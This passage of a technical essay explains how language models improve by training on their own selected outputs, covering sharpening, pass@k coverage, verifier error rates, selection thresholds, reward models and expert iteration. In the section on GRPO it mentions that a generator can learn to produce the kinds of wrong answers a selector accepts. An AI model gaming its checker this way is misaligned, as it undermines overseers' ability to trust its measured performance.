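In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) give this idea a mathematical form, which they call sharpening. A language model can easily calculate the probability of a given reply, but finding its most probable reply is much harder. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists believe there is none. The usual shortcut, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step, and it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose a reply starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, three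 continuations are equally likely, so each complete reply has a probability of 20%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete reply has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding misses this reply because it starts with A.

Sharpening moves probability toward the replies that were already most likely under the original model. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the original model's most probable reply. They prove that greedy decoding always finds any reply with a probability above one half. In the example, training only has to raise the B reply from 36% to just over 50% to guarantee that greedy decoding finds it.

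To sharpen a model, the developer samples n replies to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest log-probability under the original model. The same model generates and scores the replies, so selection adds no outside information. The method can raise accuracy only if the replies to which the model assigns high probability also tend to be correct.

Huang and colleagues first tested selection without training, on seven models and six tasks. Keeping the most probable of 50 replies beat ordinary sampling for every model and task. It beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, but not for every model. They then fine-tuned on the selected replies in four cases where selection looked promising. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, gained 19% on MATH relative to its accuracy with greedy decoding, 12% on a set of true-or-false logic questions, and 2% on GSM8K.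 Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with a margin of error of 5.6. Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, which probably inflates these figures.

The method can also favour short replies, which tend to have higher probabilities than long ones because fewer numbers are multiplied together. On GSM8K, this led one OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, to skip its working and make more mistakes. The model collapse experiment of Shumailov and colleagues also favoured high-probability text, and the model became worse at predicting Wikipedia. Favouring probable text can help with mathematics problems, where the most probable answer is often right, but a model of Wikipedia must also predict less probable sentences.

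Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) take the argument about computation much further in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They start two small models from random weights. One writes short programs in a very simple language that can still express any computation. The other learns to predict the bytes those programs print. Neither trains on any text, images or sound from the real world.

The selector in this loop scores each program by how useful it is to the learner. Cowsik and colleagues compared the training step that each output would produce with the direction in which the learner had moved over the second half of its training so far. Outputs that the learner has already mastered would produce almost no change, and random ones would produce changes that do not match its recent progress. High scores go to outputs that extend something it has been learning. Rewarding programs for being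 difficult to predict would have failed, because a program could score well by printing random bytes, which teach the learner nothing.

With more computation, the learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music that it had never seen. Progress was much slower with programs drawn at random from the same language. A search of 164 million random programs found none that printed the Fibonacci sequence, while the trained program-writer had found one by round 512. Training on hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

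These results do not contradict the inequality, because the learner acquired no facts about the world. It learned to detect patterns such as repetition and nesting, and it can apply that skill to whatever precedes the byte it must predict. After seeing enough examples of reversed strings, for instance, it reversed new ones almost perfectly without further training. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish this universal structure from contingent information, such as names and dates, which a model can get only from the world. A little outside information entered their experiment, since they used real web text and DNA to choose the training settings. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the experiment does not show whether the method would help a large model.

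### How many samples it takes

A selector can only work with what the generator produces. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but the number varies widely.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
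|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 64% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

Long solutions easily become this rare. If a proof has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 1,250 attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 80% makes that once in 87. Modest improvements on easy problems can therefore greatly raise the success rate on much harder problems that share steps with them. This is the rationale for starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) recommends.

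Training on many problems at once also helps. Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems, each with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, and samples sixteen attempts at each. The model will solve about 160 of them at least once. Whether training on those solutions helps it solve the other 9,840 depends on how much the solutions to different problems have in common.

Huang and colleagues prove that this dependence on coverage is unavoidable for any method that only samples replies and looks up their probabilities. They define a coverage coefficient as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability the original model gives its most probable reply. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. In the worst case, the number of samples these methods need grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. Filtering replies and fine-tuning on them comes close to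 this minimum, so a better filter would not help much.

Reinforcement learning can do better than filtering if it explores, deliberately trying replies that the current model would seldom produce. For a simplified family of models with d adjustable numbers, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples an exploring algorithm needs grows only as a power of d. The number that filtering needs can grow exponentially. The algorithm uses the fact that, in these models, the probability of one reply gives a lot of information about the probabilities of others. The paper's experiments tested only filtering, so it shows the advantage of exploration only in theory.

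The outputs a model can already produce rarely set an absolute limit on what training can reach. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that standard training cannot reach outputs whose initial probability is exactly zero, but a language model normally gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. By that definition, a model that can produce every string can solve any problem whose solution fits in its output. The boundary excludes such problems only if the number of attempts is limited or the sampling method rules out unlikely tokens.

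### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In 2025 a dispute began over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve new problems or only to solve familiar ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checked each answer. The tests covered mathematics, code and problems with images, and allowed each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose.

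One experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, as it trained on competition mathematics. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems it solved.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain came early. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's score with a single attempt rose by about three points, while its score with 256 attempts fell by more than four.

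Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the original model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. For just two problems, they also calculated how probable the trained model's solutions were under the original model, and found that the solutions resembled those the original was already likely to write.

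By contrast, a model distilled by training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts. This fits the information-theoretic account, since a teacher's solution can contain a method, unlike a verdict of right or wrong.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems whose answers seemed easy to guess, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The original model had answered six that they could judge clearly, and it had at least one valid solution for five of them. Guessing is less of a problem in programming, because a program has to pass every test, and the programming results showed the same pattern.

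Even if Yue and colleagues are right, selection has a lot of room to improve models. After 450 steps, the trained model solved 28% of held-out problems in one attempt, while the original could solve 69% in 256 attempts. A perfect version of the same training would close that gap of about 40 points without teaching the model to solve anything new. With three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model also solved at least as many held-out problems in 256 attempts as the original did, so training did not always reduce coverage.

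Some of the 2026 evidence supports the view that training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that, with greedy decoding, a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is a weak test of the limits of training, because the untrained model already succeeded on these problems in nearly a quarter of its attempts. The same study found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that training changed their final outputs but not how they represented arithmetic errors.

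*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, identified 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but had one by the end. These features are evidence that training built something new, but they do not show that the model can solve problems it could not solve before.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, arguing that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide real gains. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, it is practically certain to solve that problem within 256 attempts, so more practice on it cannot raise pass@256. The practice can still narrow the model's range of methods, and the model may then lose the ability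 to solve other problems. Most of standard training goes to problems like this.

To test the argument, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model became able to solve some of them, mostly early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

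They then trained a version of the model only on problems where all eight of the current model's attempts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above that of the original model. Selecting correct outputs from those attempts would have left nothing to train on. Their method lowers the probability of the wrong answers, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones the model has not yet produced. So some forms of reinforcement learning can still work without correct samples, although training on selected outputs cannot.

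Chen and colleagues built this into a method that concentrates training on unsolved problems, and compared it with the original model and with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 53.3% for the original model, 46.7% after GRPO and 63.3% after their method. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the improvement over the original is three problems. On the other three benchmarks, their method scored within half a percentage point of the original.

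Failing a problem 256 times also does not show that the original model could never solve it. If its success rate was 1 in 1,000, it would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Some of the newly solvable problems may therefore be ones the original model solved rarely and training made it solve more often. That would be useful, because few users can run thousands of attempts, but it would not refute the claim that the original model could already produce these solutions.

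Losses are easier to establish than gains, because a problem that the original model solved was certainly within its reach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which tested one family of models on two mathematics benchmarks, found that its training method helped mostly by preserving the ability to solve problems that the original model solved only occasionally. Such problems matter most when a program can check many attempts and pick one that works. When a user sees only one answer, ordinary training with GRPO may be better. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, GRPO reached 39.6% on a single attempt, compared with 37.1% for Chen and colleagues' method.

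## How accurately outputs must be judged

The third premise is that the selector can keep the good outputs and discard enough of the bad ones. Otherwise, sampling good outputs doesn't help. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) describes a selector by the share of right answers it keeps, φ (phi), and the share of wrong answers it keeps, ψ (psi). A perfect selector has φ = 1 and ψ = 0, while one that picks at random has φ = ψ.

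Suppose the generator is wrong 60% of the time, φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.3. Out of 100 answers, the selector keeps 36 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. The kept set is then 67% right (36 out of 54), up from 40%. For a generator with error rate p, the share of right answers in the kept set is

a = (1 − p)φ / ((1 − p)φ + pψ).

Selection therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by φ/ψ. In the example, φ/ψ is 3, so the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1.

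### The generation-verification gap

The improvement from 40% to 67% is an example of the generation-verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define for any measure of quality. Let J(f) be the average quality of the outputs of a generator f. A verifier g scores each output, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it. Reweighting the outputs gives a new distribution, f[w]. The gap is

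gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

For answers that are either right or wrong, this works out as

gap = p(1 − p)(φ − ψ) / (share of answers kept),

which in the example is 0.24 × 0.6 / 0.54, or 27 percentage points. The gap is positive whenever φ is larger than ψ. It shrinks toward zero when the generator is nearly always right and, unless the selector is perfect, also when it is nearly always wrong.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for improvement and then averages over prompts. In the example, the improvement is about 27 of a possible 60 points, or 44%. Both measures describe the outputs before any training, so they exclude any rise in test scores that comes only from fine-tuning the model to write its answers in the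 expected format.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. The first is computational. Checking a completed Sudoku requires reading each row, column and box once, but solving it can require searching through many combinations. Most computer scientists believe that many problems of this kind can't be solved nearly as fast as their solutions can be checked.

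Judging a fact is easier than stating it, much as picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. A language model judging a statement only has to choose between "true" and "false", but to state the fact it must produce a whole sequence of tokens correctly. The gap between judging and producing is hardest to measure for aesthetic quality. People can recognise great prose without being able to write it, but there is no answer key to check their judgments against.

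Judging loses its advantage over generating when a model must write the standard that others will judge by, since writing the standard is itself generation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that a model that can assess a given solution may still leave out valid ones when it has to list the acceptable answers. It also discusses an earlier result in the opposite direction, in which language models were better at writing tests for programs than at telling which tests were correct.

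### How large the gap is in practice

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained for chat. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model judge each answer once, and compared the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of all 128.

Models with little training compute, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama 2 7B, solved some problems in the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, but nearly every method of judging their own answers gave them no gain. One exception was a multiple-choice method with a strict cut-off, which gave the smallest Qwen-2 model a gap of 3.4 points in one comparison. In larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute when the judge reasoned step by step before giving a score from 1 to 10, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

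Combining judging methods also helped. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, single methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7.

Sudoku shows that a task can be easy to check in theory but still too hard for a particular model to check. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 2% and gained nothing from checking its own answers. For the 72-billion-parameter model, 9% of all attempts were correct, compared with 26% of the attempts it accepted.

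On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so asking it to check its answer adds little.

Davidson and colleagues taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a fictional disease. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could state them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. When the researchers changed a fact and trained on the new version, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. A selector with this weakness would let outdated answers into the training data.

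They found similar patterns in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, so φ was 0.80 and ψ was 0.12. If those rates held for its own answers, selection would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. They probably would not, because the researchers made up the incorrect scores, whereas a model's own mistakes are answers it already treats as plausible. This difference may explain why Song and colleagues, who had models judge their own answers, found almost no gap for trivia.

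### Whose mistakes the verifier has to catch

A verifier's error rates depend on both the verifier and the generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as generators and as verifiers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. So ψ, the share of wrong solutions accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the verifier accepted every right solution, keeping only the solutions it accepted could multiply the odds of a right answer by at most 3.1 for the weaker generator and 1.2 for the stronger one.

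Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Song and colleagues likewise found that, for a fixed verifier, the gap shrank as the generator improved. This hinders self-improvement, because a model's mistakes become harder to catch as it gets better at a task.

Hard problems cause a different kind of error. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected many correct solutions that disagreed with their own wrong ones. In the hard group, 39% of the mistaken rejections involved this error. The kept set may therefore lack some of the problems that a model most needs to learn from.

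*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained little from checking their own work. They tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and a judge from a different model family often did better.

### A threshold for useful selection

Feng and colleagues ask how good a selector must be for a new model to learn from the answers the selector keeps. In their mathematical model, a generator assigns points to two classes with error rate p, a selector discards some of the labeled points, and a new linear classifier trains on the rest. The selector treats both classes alike and judges each point separately.

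With two classes, a wrong label pulls the classifier in exactly the opposite direction from a right one. The classifier therefore learns the correct rule if more than half the kept labels are right:

(1 − p)φ > pψ.

Rearranging gives the condition on the generator's error rate:

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

In the example, ψ/φ is 1/3, so the threshold is 75%. The generator's error rate of 60% is below that, which is consistent with 67% of the kept set being right. Without selection, φ = ψ and the threshold is 50%. With an oracle, ψ is 0 and the threshold is 100%, so any generator that is sometimes right is good enough.

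The threshold depends on the ratio of ψ to φ, so a selector with lower overall accuracy can still produce better training data. The table compares three selectors for a generator that is wrong 60% of the time.

| Selector | φ | ψ | Verdicts that are correct | Answers kept | Kept answers that are right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.30 | 78% | 54% | 67% | 75% |
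| Strict | 0.20 | 0.02 | 67% | 9% | 87% | 91% |

The strict selector rejects four fifths of the right answers, so it is less accurate overall than the lenient one. But it accepts so few wrong answers that the set it keeps has a much higher proportion of right ones. It needs about six times as much sampling as the lenient selector to produce the same amount of training data.

According to the theorem, accuracy jumps from 100% just below the threshold to 0% just above it. The jump is this abrupt because the theorem assumes unlimited data. If 51% of the kept labels are right, the 49 wrong labels in every 100 cancel out 49 of the right ones, leaving a surplus of 2 right labels. With infinitely many examples, random variation averages out completely, so even this small surplus determines the rule the classifier learns. At 49%, the surplus is of wrong labels, and the classifier learns the reverse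 of the correct rule.

With a finite dataset, random variation remains. The average push per example toward the right label is proportional to 2a − 1, where a is the share of kept labels that are right, so matching the result of perfect labels takes roughly 1/(2a − 1)² times as many examples. This is about 9 times as many when a is 67% and 2,500 times as many when a is 51%. The trained model's accuracy therefore changes gradually around the threshold, and a selector barely above the threshold is of little practical use.

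More data cannot remove a selector's systematic errors. In simulations where the selector was itself a linear classifier, tilted 15 degrees away from the true rule, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more. This is probably because the new model learned the selector's tilt more precisely from the larger datasets.

### Tests on eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues then tried selection on a task with exact answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1% of the true values.

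With greedy decoding, the model was right 20.2% of the time. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers as it goes, then produced 50 candidates for each matrix. At least one candidate was right for 60.4% of matrices, but the one the model rated most probable was right for only 19.2%. The model's own probabilities therefore didn't help pick out the correct answers. Huang and colleagues had found that choosing the most probable reply often helps language models, so whether a model's confidence can be used to select outputs depends on the task.

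An external check worked much better. The researchers generated a large set of predictions, kept the roughly 20% that were within 1% of the truth, and trained a new transformer on them from scratch. Feng and colleagues report in a poster that accuracy at a looser 2% tolerance rose from 67% to 95%. A transformer trained on unselected predictions did worse than the generator, even with 10 million of them.

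Feng and colleagues also weakened the check so that it randomly let through some wrong predictions. With 10 million examples, the new model outperformed the generator once the threshold from the formula, 1/(1 + ψ/φ), reached about 0.65. They call this close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but that error rate was about 0.80. At 0.65, the check let through about 54% of wrong predictions, and only about a third of the kept predictions were right.

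So selection worked even though the kept outputs were less accurate than the two-class theory requires. One reason may be that wrong numerical predictions do not all err in the same direction, and many are nearly right. The new model also only had to beat a generator that was right 20% of the time, which is much easier than learning the rule perfectly.

The second experiment used news summaries, for which no exact check exists. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a dataset of articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared three ways to choose which of its summaries to train on. The first kept those that shared the most words with the professional summary, the second kept those most predictable to Llama 2 itself, and the third kept those most predictable to the newer Llama 3.

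Selecting summaries by their word overlap with professional ones worked best. A model trained on the top eighth of the generated summaries scored higher on that same measure than a model trained on all the professional summaries. Training on Llama 2's selections also produced a better model than the one that generated the summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were no better than random ones.

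Feng and colleagues explain that the likelihood Llama 3 assigns to a Llama 2 summary is only weakly related to the summary's quality. A selector has to separate a particular generator's good outputs from its bad ones, and a model that writes better summaries may not be able to do that. Llama 2 tended to select summaries that were easy to learn from, which helped when the training set was small.

However, this is weak evidence for self-improvement because Llama 2 was choosing among articles as well as summaries, and most of those articles were not in its original training set. As Feng and colleagues point out, the new articles added new information. The result also does not conflict with the finding in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that judges from other model families often do better, because neither model gave a verdict on quality.

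### Wrong verdicts in reinforcement learning

A generative model does not have to settle on one answer, so it can improve even above the threshold. Suppose the generator is wrong 90% of the time, and φ and ψ are still 0.9 and 0.3. Only 25% of the kept answers are right, so a two-class model would learn the wrong rule. But a generative model that imitates the kept set goes from 10% right to 25% right. Each further round triples the odds of a right answer again, raising accuracy to 50% and then 75%.

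*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for GRPO, which raises the probability of answers that score above the average of their group. If φ is larger than ψ, right answers score higher on average and eventually replace wrong ones. Errors in the verdicts then slow learning but do not change the final result. If φ is smaller than ψ, the model gets steadily worse. In experiments with a small model on Python programming, accuracy rose when φ was larger than ψ and fell when it was smaller, as predicted. The proof does not cover a generator that learns to produce the kinds of wrong answers a selector accepts, which can raise ψ during training.

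How much error is tolerable in practice depends on how the mistakes are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the results for every attempt at a problem. If this happens with a probability q below 0.5, the average update still points in the right direction, but its size is multiplied by 1 − 2q, which leaves 40% of it when q is 0.3.

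When trained with correct results, the model passed about 89% of tests. Reversing up to 20% of the results lowered the pass rate by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two, although the margins of error allow for larger drops. Reversing 40% lowered performance substantially. At a rate of 10%, reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm than reversing those of whole groups.

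They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model scored 0.90 with real tests, 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge result comes from a single run.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors every time a problem came up, so the errors could average out, whereas a mistake in an answer key is the same every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined earlier claims that models learn mathematics almost as well from answer keys that are entirely wrong. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed these, the trained model's accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct keys, and no higher than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer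 in the right format.

Ordinary human errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the uncorrected version were 5% to 12% less accurate. In mathematics, accuracy fell by 1.5% when only a tenth of the answers in the key were wrong. For a problem with a wrong key, φ is close to zero because the checking program always rejects the right answer and rewards the model whenever it gives the wrong answer in the key.

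### When stricter selection makes things worse

Even a selector that makes no mistakes needs a threshold for how close a numerical answer must be to count as right. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses the choice of threshold for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs.

A model with d weights, fitted to n real examples, has a typical prediction error of about √(d/n), in units of the noise in the real data. It makes predictions for m new inputs, and the developer adds random noise of size σ to each. An oracle keeps the predictions that are within δ of the truth, and the developer refits the model to those.

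Adding noise seems harmful, but without it the model would learn nothing. All its predictions would fit its existing weights exactly, so refitting to any selection of them would give the same weights back. With noise, the oracle tends to keep predictions in which the noise happened to cancel the model's error, and these lie closer to the truth. As long as √(d/n) is smaller than either the noise or the tolerance, the error after refitting all the weights is, up to constant factors,

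(d/n) × min(1, (δ/σ)⁴) + d × σ × min(δ, σ) / m.

The first term is error left over from the original model. Once the tolerance is well below the noise, halving the tolerance divides this term by about sixteen. The second term is random error from the added noise, so too much noise makes the result worse again unless the developer generates more data. The formula holds only if there are enough accepted examples to fit the model reliably.

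A stricter tolerance can give worse results if the developer updates only some of the weights, as many cheaper fine-tuning methods do. Errors in the frozen weights then affect which examples the oracle accepts and add noise to them. With a stricter tolerance, the oracle accepts fewer examples, so this noise averages out less. Sheen and Zhou distinguish four cases.

| Relative sizes | All weights updated | Some weights frozen |
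|---|---|---|
| Tolerance larger than model error | Improves if tolerance is well below the noise | Same |
| Tolerance below model error, noise above it | Largest improvement, and stricter is better | Stricter helps at first, then hurts |
| Tolerance below noise, noise below model error | Smaller improvement | Little improvement |
| Noise below tolerance, tolerance below model error | Little improvement | Little improvement |

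In the last two cases, the noise is too small to cancel the model's errors, and a strict oracle mostly keeps inputs on which the model was already accurate. The kept data can therefore be almost perfectly accurate and still improve the model very little. The analysis covers only linear models, but the same could plausibly happen to a language model whose accepted solutions all come from problems it already solves reliably.

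### How a simple verifier narrows the search

An easy judging task can also reduce the amount of human data that training needs. Preference training usually uses a reward model, but developers can also train a chatbot directly on people's choices between pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. Using a reward model often works better, which is puzzling because, by the data processing inequality, the reward model cannot add information to the choices.

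*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a model directly on human choices and training it through a reward model lead to the same result if training is exact and generators and reward models can express the same set of preferences. The paper also compares the two routes on a summarising task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using the same human choices and training objective for both. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the directly trained model's summaries to human ones 49.7% of the time. A second pass over the same data raised this to 52.2%, while a round of training on new summaries ranked by a reward model raised it to 59.3%.

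Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a procedure for writing them. Suppose there are a million possible generators but only eight simple scoring rules, each with one generator that scores best under it. Direct training has to find one generator among a million, which takes about 20 bits of information. The two-step method first chooses among the eight scoring rules, which takes only 3 bits, and the computer then finds the matching generator without any more human data. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second step succeeds fully, the two-step method is equivalent to direct training restricted to generators that are optimal for some simple rule.

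This depends on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones, which is often true in practice. It also depends on the right rule being simple. In support of the second condition, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that reward models much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the generator's size.

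If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which are about as simple to write as to judge. The reward model raised the success rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They then scored full summaries by their overlap with a hidden human-written summary. To judge by that standard, a reward model would need the hidden text, and a generator with that text could copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this test.

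Swamy and colleagues tested six explanations and present theirs as the one they failed to refute, but their experiments used small models and variants of a single task. If their explanation is right, developers with a limited budget for human judgements should spend it on training a selector whenever good outputs are easier to recognise than to write.

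## Selection by checking answers in mathematics, code and games

Selection is most reliable when a fixed rule determines whether an output is good. A board game has a winner, an equation has a solution, and a program either prints the required output or does not. These tasks also have the longest record of models improving by training on their own selected outputs, starting with board games.

### Search and imitation in board games

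*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) tested a training loop called expert iteration on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. The loop uses a neural network, called the apprentice, that picks a move in a single step, and a slower player, called the expert, that simulates thousands of games from the current position before it moves. The apprentice trains on the expert's moves, and the improved apprentice then guides the expert's next simulations.

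At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

r/n + c × √(ln N / n) + w × π / (n + 1).

Here N is the number of simulations that passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, r is the number of those that ended in a win, and π is the probability that the apprentice gives the move. The constants c and w set the balance between the terms. The first term favours moves that have won, the second favours moves that the search has hardly tried, and the third favours moves that the apprentice rates as probable. The third term shrinks as n grows, so the simulated results gradually come to matter more than the apprentice's probabilities. The rules of Hex determine who won each simulated game, so nobody has to judge a move.

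Anthony and colleagues began with a search for the board game Hex that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. A network trained on 400,000 of its moves matched it without searching, winning 87 of 162 games. When they added this network to the search, the combined search beat the original in 97% of games. The network halved the search's speed, but doubling the original search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. After more rounds of training, the combined search won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran the same number of simulations, and 59% when MoHex ran ten times as many.

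The training target also affected playing strength. One network learned only which move the search chose, while another learned how the search divided its simulations among all the moves. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 57% against the first.

DeepMind independently developed the same method for Go. Its program AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate, used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as the Hex system. Even at the end of training, search produced much better moves than the network alone. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 Elo and its network without search at 3,055, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it beat the current one. AlphaZero, the successor that also learned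 chess and shogi, dropped this test and still improved. It beat the chess program Stockfish by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match, with the rest drawn.

*Learning to Play* (2026) describes such results as learning and reasoning beyond the human level, but only within board games of this kind. A computer can simulate the consequences of any move in Go because the rules are complete, but few language tasks have such a simulator.

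### Solutions filtered by their final answers

For a language model, repeated sampling can replace search, and an answer key can replace the game's rules. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues did this in *STaR* (2022) with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and had the new model try the questions again.

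This loop stalls once the model gets all the remaining questions wrong, because failed questions contribute nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each failed question and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed this hint before training, so each example looked as if the model had solved the question unaided. The hint let them sample from p(reasoning | question, answer) instead of p(reasoning | question), which can make useful reasoning much more likely.

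Hints helped GPT-J learn addition. The model at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round with hints raised this to 32%. Without hints, it generally did badly on longer sums until it had learned the shorter ones. After 16 rounds, STaR solved 89.5% of sums with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps.

The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and on the school problems of GSM8K.

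| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
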